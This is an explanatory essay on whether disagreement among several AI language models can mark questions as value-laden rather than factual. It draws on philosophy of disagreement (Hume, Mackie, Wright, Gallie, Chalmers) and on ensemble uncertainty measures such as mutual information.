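# Cross-model disagreement as a signal separating factual from value-laden questions

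## The idea and the argument behind it

Cross-model disagreement is the degree to which different AI models give different answers to the same question. It is easy to measure because it needs no answer key. Anyone with access to several large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can ask them all the same question and compare the replies. One proposed use is to sort questions by type. If the models agree, the question is probably factual, which means that once its wording is settled, the state of the world determines the answer, whether or not anyone knows it. If they disagree, the question is probably value-laden, which means that two people could accept all the same facts and still answer differently. The question may instead rest on a contested premise, which is a definition, standard or background assumption on which informed people disagree.

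Researchers already use cross-model disagreement for other purposes. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, treat it as a sign that a model has got a fact wrong. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), a study of how models label political texts, recommends it for finding texts that are hard to classify. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses it to decide where experts should clarify the labelling instructions, and *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) uses it to find conflicts and gaps in developers' rules for their models. Nobody appears to have directly measured how well disagreement separates factual from value-laden questions, so the case for that use has to rest on these related studies.

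### One panel, three questions

A *panel* is a set of five models from five developers that each answer the same question without seeing the others' answers. Lenz Research used such a panel in *Beyond Benchmarks*, where five leading models each judged 1,000 claims that users had sent to a fact-checking platform. Suppose a panel receives three questions.

The first is the temperature at which water boils at sea level. All five models give 100 °C, or perhaps one gives 212 °F, which is the same temperature. Because the models agree, someone who accepts the proposal correctly concludes that the question is factual.

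Suppose five models are asked whether euthanasia should be legal, and three answer yes and two answer no. The proposal classifies the question as value-laden because the models disagree, and this is again correct. Euthanasia is a stock example of moral dispute in philosophy, and *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) uses it as an example of a controversial topic, with murder as the uncontroversial contrast.

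The last question is what year a certain small-town railway station opened. A local archive may hold the answer, but hardly any text on the internet mentions it. The models' guesses are 1862, 1862, 1864, 1866 and 1867, so the panel is badly split for reasons unrelated to values.

A simple way to measure these splits is to count pairs of models. Five models form ten pairs, and the disagreement score is the share of pairs whose answers differ. The boiling point scores 0. The three-to-two split on euthanasia scores 0.6, since six of the ten pairs differ. The railway station scores 0.9, because only the two models that guessed 1862 match. An overseer, the person or institution responsible for checking what AI systems do, might set a threshold of 0.5 and *flag*, or mark, every question above it. This would flag both euthanasia and the railway station. Raising the threshold would make the problem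 worse, since euthanasia would lose its flag before the railway station, which is a factual question. The railway station scores higher partly because five models can never score above 0.6 on a yes-or-no question, while a question with many possible answers can reach 1. Scores are therefore comparable only between questions of the same form.

Ambiguous wording can also make models' answers differ when the models don't disagree. Moore and colleagues point out that someone may oppose euthanasia morally but not legally, or the reverse, so one model may answer a question about morality while another answers one about law.

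### How a language model comes by its answers

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers build it in two stages.

In *pretraining*, the developer runs a huge amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. No one labels the text as true or false, but a model that predicts text well has to reproduce what the text contains. Thousands of pages give the boiling point of water as 100 °C. There are pages with arguments for and against euthanasia. Very few pages mention the railway station, so the model produces a year that is plausible for a station of that sort.

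After pretraining, a model can continue any text, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. *Post-training* gives it that behaviour. The developer first trains it on example conversations. Then human raters, or other AI models in their place, compare alternative answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Some developers also write down how they want the model to behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), for example, ranks instructions by authority, sets default behaviour and serves as a target for training. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is the equivalent for Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company uses the document at several stages of training, and the model uses it to produce training examples.

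The proposal relies on this division between pretraining and post-training. Pretraining supplies most of a model's facts, and developers would have little reason to train a correct fact out of a model. On a question like euthanasia, the pretraining text contains several answers, and post-training strongly influences which one the model gives, if any. Under the constitution, a model should offer several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. Five models trained on rules like that might each give a balanced survey of the euthanasia debate, which would look like agreement. The overseer may have to require a yes or no answer to see any disagreement.

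Answers can also differ because software ordinarily draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so a single model can give different answers to the same question. How much its answers vary is its *within-model variation*. Anyone who asks each model only once can mistake this for cross-model disagreement. If all five models were exact copies, each with an even chance of answering yes or no, any two would differ half the time, and the average score would be 0.5 from random sampling alone. The overseer therefore has to ask each model repeatedly and compare the spread within models with the spread between them.

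Asking a model the same question repeatedly might also help with the railway station. A model with no record of the date may well guess differently each time, whereas one with a trained leaning on euthanasia may give the same reply ten times out of ten. But models can also be consistently wrong. In an example from Gorbett and Jana, one model confidently answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, when the right year is 1941, and a second model assigns the 1942 answer a low probability. Each model could respond the same way every time, and the disagreement would still be about a fact.

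### What "independently trained" can mean

Models are independently trained, in the ordinary sense, if they come from separate training runs. A panel of models from separate companies that each chose their own training text, raters and rules is better than a panel of five versions of one company's model.

Statisticians define "independent" more strictly. Two models' errors are independent if learning that one model is wrong on a question doesn't change the chance that the other is wrong. If each model errs on one question in ten and their errors are independent, both are wrong on one question in a hundred. If the same faulty sources caused all the errors in both models, both are wrong on one question in ten, and the second model adds nothing as a check.

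Training models separately does not give them independence of this kind. Developers use much of the same public text, so a mistake that is common in that text can reach every model in the panel. This produces correlated errors, meaning that different models get the same questions wrong more often than they would by chance. Values can spread in a similar way. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* put the company's rules in the public domain and invited other developers to adapt them, and Anthropic has released its constitution on the same terms. Values can also spread without deliberate borrowing. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* predicts that the constitution and the discussion around it will spread through training data until other companies' models learn it too.

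### The argument in three premises

The reasoning behind the proposal runs as follows.

1. Where a factual answer can be found, competent models converge on it.
2. Where the answer depends on values or on contested premises, competent models diverge.
3. The models are independent enough that their agreement does not come from a shared cause.

Therefore disagreement marks a question as value-dependent, and agreement marks it as factual.

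Philosophers made a version of this argument long before AI models existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes David Wiggins: "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence". That is close to premise 1. John Mackie drew the contrast that premise 2 needs. He thought that scientists disagree because they are speculating on inadequate evidence, while moral codes differ because they reflect different ways of life. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. The present argument is roughly Mackie's, with models in place of societies and post-training in place of ways of life. Mackie wanted to show that there are no objective values, but an overseer can leave that question open, since even someone who believes in moral truths may want to know which answers rest on moral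 judgement.

Premise 3 needs to be revised before it can support the argument. The panel's agreement about boiling water does have a shared cause, which is that water boils at 100 °C and people wrote it down. The premise has to exclude any *other* shared cause, such as a popular misconception or a common set of trained-in values.

Even with that repair, the premises do not fully support the conclusion. If competent models converge whenever a factual answer can be found, their disagreement shows only that there was no such answer to find. The question may be value-laden, or it may be a factual question that is too hard to answer, like the one about the railway station. To conclude that values are at stake, one must also assume that such hard factual questions are rare, or have some way of recognising them. The inference from agreement is logically stronger, because if models always diverge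 on value-laden questions, any question they agree on must be factual. But it is a strong assumption that they always diverge, and even if they do, the answer they agree on may still be false.

A more charitable reading treats the premises as claims about tendencies. How reliable a flag is then depends on how often each kind of question splits the panel and how common each kind is. In an invented example, the panel splits on 70 per cent of value-laden questions and 20 per cent of factual ones, regardless of the batch. If a batch has 500 questions of each kind, the overseer flags 350 value-laden questions and 100 factual ones, so 78 per cent of the flags are correct. If it has 100 value-laden questions and 900 factual ones, the overseer flags 70 value-laden questions and 180 factual ones, so only 28 per cent of the flags are correct.

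This matters for reading the research, which often reports *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Here the positive cases would be value-laden questions and the score would be the panel's disagreement. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the invented example, the AUROC is 0.75 for both batches because it doesn't depend on how common each kind of question is. A panel can therefore have a respectable AUROC even when most of its flags are wrong.

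### Four possible outcomes

Crossing the panel's behaviour with the true nature of the question gives four cells.

| | The panel agrees: no flag | The panel disagrees: flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Factual question** | *Correct silence.* Settled facts, such as the boiling point of water; also errors that all the models share | *False alarm.* Obscure or difficult facts, such as the opening year of the railway station; also one model's confident mistake |
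| **Value-laden question, or one with a contested premise** | *Miss.* Values that nearly everyone holds; values that the models share through training; a common habit of not taking sides | *Correct flag.* Disputed values, such as the legality of euthanasia; also disputed standards, such as where to draw the poverty line |

Model disagreement cannot flag value-laden questions on which all the models agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as examples of nearly universal moral belief that pain is bad and that parents have a responsibility to care for their children. Any sensible panel of models will agree on both, but their agreement doesn't make either a plain matter of fact. Missing these questions may do little damage, because hardly anyone would want to decide them differently. Missing questions on which the models agree but people do not is worse. *Arbiters of Ambivalence*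 (2025) uses the term "no-consensus questions" for those that have several valid answers and on which people are likely to disagree. If a panel returns a single answer to one of these, the overseer gets no hint that there was anything to decide.

A false alarm at least draws someone's attention. In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) take a similar view of disagreement in software testing. They treat agreement between models as weak evidence of correctness, since models share training data and defaults, and disagreement as strong evidence that something deserves a look. They add that two different outputs may both be acceptable. Their position is more modest than the three-premise argument, because it gives a reason to examine the cases where models disagree (the right-hand column of the table) but doesn't give a reason to trust the cases where they agree (the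 left-hand column).

### Why an overseer wants the distinction

A hospital might ask an AI model for the maximum safe dose of a drug, or whether a limited budget should go to an expensive treatment for a few patients or a cheap one for many. If the model gets the dose wrong, anyone with evidence can correct it. Clinical trials can show what each treatment achieves, but they can't settle the budget question. Someone with the standing to decide, such as a hospital board or a health ministry, has to weigh a large benefit to a few patients against a small benefit to many.

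It is an open question who has that standing with respect to the models themselves. Jared Moore, in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Can AI Hold Consistent Values?*, asks how to determine which values models should have and who should decide. Developers are wary of the role. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company does not train its models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Yet a developer does something similar on a small scale whenever its model answers a value-laden question as though it were factual and the user trusts the answer. The developer's training choices have then decided the question, possibly without either the developer or the user noticing.

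The distinction also affects what an overseer may do with the panel's answers. On a factual question, the overseer can reasonably go with the majority, because models that are usually right and err independently are more reliable together than alone. A three-to-two majority on a value-laden question such as euthanasia carries no such weight, because the models are not citizens and nobody appointed them to decide such questions.

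Many real questions are partly factual and partly value-laden, and each part needs its own treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often disagree about the death penalty because they hold different beliefs about its effects. Those beliefs are open to evidence. If an overseer saw the panel of models split and handed the entire question to a legislature, the factual part would go unchecked.

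## Factual questions, value-laden questions and contested premises

The death-penalty debate is only partly factual, so an overseer needs a way to tell the factual part from the rest. The overseer wants a flag on value-laden questions and on questions with a contested premise, but not on factual questions, however hard. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers mentions the question of whether the number of odd digits in the first 10<sup>100</sup> digits of pi is odd or even. Nobody can count that many digits, but the answer doesn't depend on anyone's values.

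Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about how clean this division can be.

### Is and ought

The usual starting point is a paragraph in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), which Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* counts among the most talked-about in the book. Hume noticed that writers on morals begin with statements about what is the case, for instance about God or human affairs, and then slide into statements about what people ought to do. He argued that an "ought" expresses a new relation, so the writer must explain how it can follow from statements that contain no "ought".

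Even if the death penalty deters murder, it does not follow that the state ought to execute murderers. The conclusion does follow if one adds that the state ought to use whatever punishment deters murder best, but that premise is itself an "ought". Two people can accept the same deterrence figures and reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about that premise, without either reasoning badly.

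Hume's Law is the claim that no "is" entails an "ought", although Millgram (1997) notes in *Hume on Practical Reasoning (Treatise 463-469)* that the interpretation of Hume's own paragraph on this is controversial. Sorting factual from value-laden questions requires only the weaker point that a practical conclusion needs a premise about values.

### Two places where the line blurs

Some words describe and evaluate at once. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called the concepts behind words such as "treachery", "brutality" and "courage" *thick*, in contrast to thin ones such as "good" and "right", which describe little. Hilary Putnam's main example in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) was "cruel". A historian can call a king exceptionally cruel to report something that documents can support, and someone can call a child's teacher cruel to criticise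 the teacher.

Putnam doubted that "cruel" can be split into a description, "deliberately causes great suffering", and a judgment, "and that is bad". Before there were anaesthetics, surgeons knowingly caused terrible suffering, but most of them were not cruel. To exclude them, the description has to specify which suffering is unjustified, and that is itself an evaluation. Even if no general split is possible, people can usually separate the description from the judgment in a particular case. They can establish what the king did, and to whom, before they argue about whether to condemn him.

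Values also enter science when someone decides that the evidence is good enough. According to Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, mid-twentieth-century philosophers tried to confine values to how scientists come up with ideas, and to justify those ideas by reason and evidence alone. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this cannot be done. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad, morally, it would be to be wrong. In Rudner's example, anyone would want to be surer that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. This is the argument from *inductive risk*, the risk of error in going beyond the evidence.

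Two people who agree on the evidence can still disagree about whether a drug is safe if they weigh the possible errors differently. Suppose that approving a harmful drug is *K* times as bad as withholding a harmless one, and that *p* is the probability that the drug is harmless. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *K* from approval and *p* from withholding, so approval is better when *p* is greater than *K*/(*K* + 1). If two assessors both put *p* at 0.97, the one who sets *K* at 9 needs a probability above 0.90 and calls the drug safe, but the one who sets *K* at 99 needs a probability above 0.99 and doesn't call it safe.

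The natural objection is that scientists should report the 0.97 and let somebody else decide. Rudner replied that reporting a probability of 0.97 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.97, so the same problem arises again. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele agrees with critics who faulted Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. Even if Rudner's reply is correct, whether someone reports 0.97 or 0.96 usually matters much less than whether they announce that a drug is safe. Asking for a probability instead of a verdict therefore removes much of the value judgement from the answer, though perhaps not all of it.

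### Four causes of disagreement

Disagreement can come from a difference in values alone. Two patients may both believe that a treatment will give them six more months of life, mostly in pain, but only one may think the treatment is worth having.

Disagreement can also come from different definitions. Chalmers calls a dispute *verbal* when it arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. People argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once someone distinguishes these two meanings, there is nothing left to argue about.

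To detect merely verbal disputes, Chalmers recommends banning the disputed word and seeing whether the parties still disagree about something. People who argue about whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife, so their dispute is not merely verbal. When the dispute is over what X is, the parties label their definitions X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> and look for a remaining disagreement about either. In a dispute about free will, "freedom<sub>1</sub>" might be the ability to do what one wants and "freedom<sub>2</sub>" the ability to be the ultimate source of one's choices. If the parties then disagree about which of the two is required for moral responsibility, they have found a real issue.

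*(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* places a heavy burden of proof on anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal, because philosophers tend to choose their words carefully. Chalmers adds that no sentence is verbal in itself, since the same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a factual dispute between another, depending on what else they believe. Members of the panel may therefore disagree about a flagged question for different reasons. Apparent agreement can also be verbal, when people accept the same sentence but mean different things by it.

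Disputes about the proper use of some concepts continue even after everyone has explained what they mean. W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, imagined a championship in a game like skittles, with no scores and no judges, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction and another for swerve, and each team's supporters call it the true champion. The supporters all know about the other styles but still disagree.

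Gallie gave five defining conditions for an essentially contested concept. People use it to credit someone with a valued achievement; the achievement is complex; people can rank its parts in different orders of importance; it can change unpredictably with circumstances; and each side knows that others contest its use of the concept. People who merely use one word for two different things could also meet these conditions, so Gallie added two more. All sides must trace their use back to a common example whose authority they accept, and their rivalry must plausibly help to keep that example's achievement alive or develop it. His real cases were art, democracy, social justice and the Christian life, and he admitted that none fits perfectly. He wondered whether the rivalry over democracy might just inflame conflict between nations.

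Chalmers's labels are still useful here, although they do not end the dispute. Suppose "democracy<sub>1</sub>" means that citizens can vote a government out and "democracy<sub>2</sub>" means that they take a continuous part in political life. People may agree about which countries have each and still argue about which is more worth having, which is largely a disagreement about values.

Finally, people may disagree because the evidence has not settled the facts. Rival scientific hypotheses can look like Gallie's rival teams. But Gallie pointed out that scientists broadly accept certain general methods for choosing between hypotheses, and that most theories eventually suffer a "definite or judicial knock-out", which never happens to essentially contested concepts.

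### Mackie's argument and the realist replies

An observer who sees only that people disagree has to infer why. The best-known attempt to do this for morality is John Mackie's argument from relativity in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Mackie granted that variation in moral codes does not by itself entail anything about whether values are objective, and argued by inference to the best explanation. He thought differences in ways of life explain the variation much better than the alternative, that objective values exist but most people perceive them badly.

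Moral realists, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, have several replies. One is that people share more moral principles than it seems, but apply them in different circumstances or with different factual beliefs. Mackie anticipated this and answered that people often judge by immediate reaction, without applying any principle. Realists also argue that self-interest and upbringing distort moral judgement far more than they distort chemistry, so we should expect more disagreement about morals even if there are moral facts. A third reply is that philosophers disagree just as persistently about free will, and about Mackie's own conclusion, without inferring that there is no truth to find.

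Wright (2001), in *On Being in a Quandary*, sets out an everyday version of the same reasoning. If there were a fact about whether snails are delicious, people who disagree should be able to find it out and reach consensus. They plainly cannot, so there is no fact. The argument is valid, and its first premise is plausible for deliciousness, since it is hard to see how food could be delicious if no one could ever appreciate it. The same premise is not plausible for the year a railway station opened, because every record of it may have burned. Lasting disagreement therefore counts against there being a fact only when there is independent reason to think people could have discovered it.

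Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, draw a milder conclusion than Mackie. They argue that when reasonable people disagree deeply about what to do, the rational response is to be uncertain both about which answer is right and about whether there is a single right answer.

### Cognitive command

Crispin Wright also proposed a criterion for telling factual subjects from others, first in his book *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). He introduces it in a 2001 paper with pairs of claims. One pair is that snails are delicious and that the snails eaten in France live in Scotland. Another is that infidelity is all right provided nobody gets hurt and that affairs sometimes support a marriage. The first claim in each pair can lead to what he calls a dispute of inclination, and the second to a dispute of fact.

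He then compares forming a belief with taking a photograph. If two cameras produce incompatible pictures of the same scene, at least one camera was faulty or misused. Similarly, if people who form beliefs on a subject are registering something that exists independently of them, a conflict between their beliefs means that something went wrong for at least one of them.

A subject has *cognitive command* if we can know, before looking into any particular dispute, that every disagreement about it must involve a cognitive shortcoming, such as ignorance, prejudice or faulty reasoning. Wright makes exceptions for disagreements that come from vagueness in the disputed statement or in the standards for accepting it, or from differences in how much evidence people need.

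To apply the criterion, one sets aside disagreements that fall under the exceptions, such as whether a man of slightly above average height is tall, and then asks whether any that remain must involve an error. *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism and Faultless Disagreement* (Wright, 2021) gives the example of two diners who agree to leave a 12 per cent tip but come up with different amounts. At least one of them has made a mistake, in mental arithmetic or on a phone's keypad. If people give different years for the railway station, at least one of them lacks information, so that subject has cognitive command too. But if one diner finds sushi delicious and the other finds it disgusting, neither need have overlooked or miscalculated anything.

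Because the criterion makes an exception for evidence thresholds, it does not cover inductive risk. Rudner's two drug assessors may disagree without either having made an error, but their dispute is not evidence that toxicology lacks cognitive command. Disagreement alone is also not enough to show that a dispute is one of inclination, because an observer must first rule out ignorance and bad reasoning.

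### Disagreement without fault

If a subject lacks cognitive command, it seems that two people could disagree about it without either being at fault. In *Faultless Disagreement*, Kölbel (2003) defines such a case as one where A believes a proposition *p*, B believes not-*p*, and neither has made a mistake. In his example, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso and Felicity thinks the opposite. Both know the work well and have given it enough thought.

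Kölbel then presents a short proof that this can never happen. If *p*, then B believes something untrue, and if not-*p*, then A does. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them is mistaken either way, and no disagreement is faultless. The proof uses ordinary logic and assumes that it is true that *p* exactly when *p*, and that it is a mistake to believe what is not true. It doesn't depend on the subject, so it applies to disagreements about Matisse as much as to disagreements about the boiling point of water.

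Some philosophers accept the proof and say that either Olivia or Felicity is wrong. But MacFarlane (2006) points out in *Relativism and Disagreement* that if "funny" and "delicious" stood for wholly objective properties, most people would have to be humour-blind or taste-blind, given how much they differ. Others say that Olivia and Felicity do not really disagree, because each is only reporting her own preference, much as one museum visitor might say "I am tired" and another "I am not". But the two women would probably say that they do disagree. Expressivists hold that the women are voicing attitudes rather than stating truths, but then have to explain why people can reason with such statements as though they were true or false.

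Relativists hold that the same claim can be true by one person's standards and false by another's. Wright objects in the 2021 paper that on MacFarlane's version, where truth depends on who is assessing the claim, each person still has to judge that the other is mistaken. For years Wright preferred to use intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. In that logic, one can deny that both parties are free of error without having to say that one or the other is in error. By 2021 he thought this failed too, because anyone who holds a view seems committed to regarding those who reject it as wrong.

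An overseer does not need to solve the puzzle to sort questions, because a weaker sense of "faultless" is enough. Hu (2020), in *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, defends the view that both people may have formed their beliefs properly even though one belief is false. Davis (2015), in *Faultless disagreement, cognitive command, and epistemic peers*, argues that people with all the relevant information and the same standards can disagree without either handling the evidence badly, although only one of them is right. *Faultless Moral Disagreement* argues that moral realism is compatible with this kind of faultless disagreement.

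A moral realist can therefore accept the flag as a practical sorting tool. In *Disagreements*, Cohnitz and Marques describe how philosophers move from calling the disagreements on a subject faultless to denying that the subject has objective truths, but using the flag doesn't require that step. A realist can take a flag on euthanasia to mean that more data and more careful reasoning may not produce agreement, and that someone with the standing to decide should look at the question. In *Intuitionism, Realism, Relativism and Rhubarb*, Wright (2006) leaves open how far disputes of inclination extend into ethics.

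### A working test

A practical way to classify a question is to hold the facts and definitions fixed, vary the values, and see whether the answer can change. The test has four steps.

1. Replace any disputed word with an explicit definition. If there are several serious candidates, run the test with each.
2. List the relevant facts in words that all sides accept, which usually means avoiding thick words such as "cruel".
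3. Imagine two people who accept the definition and every fact on the list and who reason correctly, but who care about different things.
4. Ask whether they could still give different answers.

If two people who accept the same facts and definitions could still disagree about the answer, the question is value-laden. If they could not, but the answer changes with the definitions used, the question has a contested premise. If the answer is the same under every definition, the question is factual, even if nobody knows the answer. A partisan who denies an unwelcome statistic does not make a question value-laden, because that person has rejected one of the facts. This test is a thought experiment, but an overseer can also run a version of it on a panel of models.

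The choice of definition may itself involve values. Chalmers notes that whether an act counts as "torture" may be a verbal matter at one level, but that the label can seriously affect people's attitudes towards it. When a definition is in dispute, it is therefore worth asking what each side would gain from its preferred one.

### Six hard questions

| Question | Factual part | Definitional part | Value part |
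|---|---|---|---|
| Is Pluto a planet? | Its size, shape and orbit | What "planet" covers | Very little: whether usefulness to science or tradition should guide the word |
| Does a minimum wage reduce employment? | What happens to jobs and hours after a rise | Jobs or hours, which workers, how large a rise, over what period | None in the answer, apart from how much evidence to require |
| Is this drug safe? | Which harms it causes, and how often | Safe for whom, at what dose, compared with what | How much harm a benefit can justify, and how sure one must be |
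| Who caused the First World War? | Who decided what in 1914, and with what aims | "Cause" as trigger, necessary condition or main contribution | Who deserves blame |
| Is this country democratic? | How elections work, who can hold office, how many people take part | Which features count, and for how much | Which features are most worth having |
| Is a fetus a person? | How it develops, and when it can feel | "Person" as human organism, self-aware being or holder of legal rights | What protection it ought to have |

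The dispute over whether Pluto is a planet is almost entirely about a word. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union adopted a definition under which a planet must have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, and Pluto has not. Astronomers who dislike the definition accept the same measurements as those who like it. If a panel of models split over Pluto, a flag would correctly identify a contested premise, but the disagreement would involve hardly any values.

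Whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment is a factual question once someone specifies the terms, even though the topic is politically heated. David Card and Alan Krueger compared fast-food restaurants in New Jersey, which raised its minimum wage in 1992, with restaurants in neighbouring Pennsylvania, and found no fall in employment. David Neumark and William Wascher later used payroll records for the same episode and found that employment did fall. Their dispute was about data and methods. Economists' politics may influence which study they trust, but the number of jobs does not depend on anybody's politics. Whether to raise the wage is a separate, value-laden question, since it involves weighing some people's higher pay against any jobs that others lose.

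Thalidomide shows why "Is this *drug* safe?" needs all three columns. It caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it around 1960, many of them for morning sickness. Doctors now prescribe the same drug, under strict controls, for a cancer of the bone marrow. The patients are different, and so is the benefit that doctors weigh against the harm. Even when "safe" has a precise meaning, such as a rate of serious harm below one in ten thousand, people may demand different amounts of evidence that the rate is that low.

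Historians disagree about what caused the First World War, and the disagreement is partly about facts, such as what German leaders wanted in July 1914. Fritz Fischer put most of the responsibility on Germany, while Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), spread it across several governments. They may also mean different things by "cause". It can mean the trigger, which was Gavrilo Princip's shooting of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, or any of the many conditions without which there would have been no war. People often single out one government by judging who acted worst, and two people who have read the same archives can judge that differently.

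Gallie lists three things that people may consider most important in a *democracy*: the power of the majority to choose and remove governments, the equal chance of all citizens to reach political office, and active participation in politics at every level. A country may do well on one and badly on another. If someone stipulates that "democratic" means having contested elections, whether a country is democratic becomes a factual question. But people who care most about participation will object to that definition, so they will still disagree about values when they argue over what the word should mean.

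*Personhood* is the hardest of the six. If "person" means a living human organism, biology supports the claim that a fetus is a person. If it means a being that is aware of itself over time, a fetus is not one. Chalmers's method would ban the word. Two people might then agree about every stage of development and still disagree about whether ending a pregnancy is wrong. Chalmers calls such a dispute *bedrock*, meaning that the disagreement is real but "ought" is so basic that no simpler terms would make it clearer. Religious believers who hold that a fetus receives a soul at conception would object earlier, because they would want that on the list of facts and others would refuse to include it. The working test can be applied only after people have agreed on the list, and it offers no way to settle what belongs there.

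## Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty about facts

The first premise of the argument is that competent models converge wherever a factual answer can be found. The research behind this premise goes back to the early 1990s, when engineers began using disagreement between models to find gaps in what the models had learned. Most of that work assumes that each question has a right answer.

### Committees and ensembles

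*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) describes a way to choose which questions a learner should ask a teacher when the number of questions is limited. The method trains a committee of models on the same examples, looks for a question that half of them answer yes and half answer no, and puts that question to the teacher.

Their simplest case is a guessing game. The teacher has a hidden number between 0 and 1, and the learner picks a number and is told whether it is too high or too low. Each committee member has a guess that fits all the replies so far. If the learner picks numbers at random, most of them soon fall outside the remaining range, and the replies provide less and less information. If it picks a number that splits the committee evenly, a large committee roughly halves the range every time. Each reply then provides close to one *bit*, the information in the answer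 to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten replies shrink the range to about a thousandth of its original width.

Seung and colleagues assumed that the teacher's rule is one the learner could adopt. When the committee splits, one half must therefore be wrong, and the teacher's reply shows which. Nobody can fill the teacher's role on the question of whether euthanasia should be legal, because their reply would show only what they think.

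Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) used a similar idea in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* to estimate how far to trust a neural network. They trained several networks (they recommended five) on the same data and averaged the predictions. The networks differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training examples. All the networks should reach the same answer when the data determine it, but these random differences can lead them to different answers when the data leave the question open.

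In one experiment, researchers trained networks on images of handwritten digits and tested them on images of letters. The averaged predictions were much less certain for letters than for digits, as the researchers had hoped. But the networks agreed most on the letter I, which looks like the digit 1, so their agreement there was a shared mistake.

When five networks with the same data and design disagree in such an ensemble, it is probably because the data did not determine the answer. Commercial models can also disagree because their developers chose different training text, raters or rules of behaviour.

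### One bit for either reason

The usual measure of disagreement in this research is *mutual information*. It builds on *entropy*, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If a model gives a probability *p* to "yes" and 1 − *p* to "no", the entropy of its prediction is −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub> (1 − *p*) bits. That comes to 0 if the model is certain either way and 1 if it is at 50/50. For a panel,

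mutual information = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the standard names for these quantities. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual predictions is the *aleatoric* uncertainty, which researchers attribute to the question or the data themselves, as with a coin toss. The total minus the aleatoric uncertainty is the *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which model is right. More knowledge could reduce it.

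Two models and a yes-or-no question are enough to see how the measure behaves.

| | Model A's probability of yes | Model B's probability of yes | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of opposite answers | 1 | 0 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Leaning opposite ways | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Both at 50/50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
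| Both certain of yes | 1 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The averaged prediction is 50/50 in each of the first three rows, so total uncertainty alone can't distinguish them. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) addresses this problem when choosing which examples to label next. Methods based on total uncertainty can keep selecting cases that are simply noisy. If two models both put a coin toss at 50/50, seeing another toss won't help to choose between them. Mutual information is high for questions on which the averaged prediction is uncertain but each model's own prediction is confident.

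Mutual information removes some of the false alarms on the obscure factual question about the railway station, which scored 0.9 on the simple pairwise count. Suppose each of the five models spreads its probability evenly over the ten years from 1860 to 1869. Single answers from any two models would differ nine times out of ten, but the mutual information is 0 because all the models make the same prediction. The measure doesn't help when each model is certain of its answer. With the earlier guesses (1862 twice, then 1864, 1866 and 1867), the mutual information is 1.92 bits, higher than the 0.97 bits for a three-to-two split on euthanasia among equally certain models.

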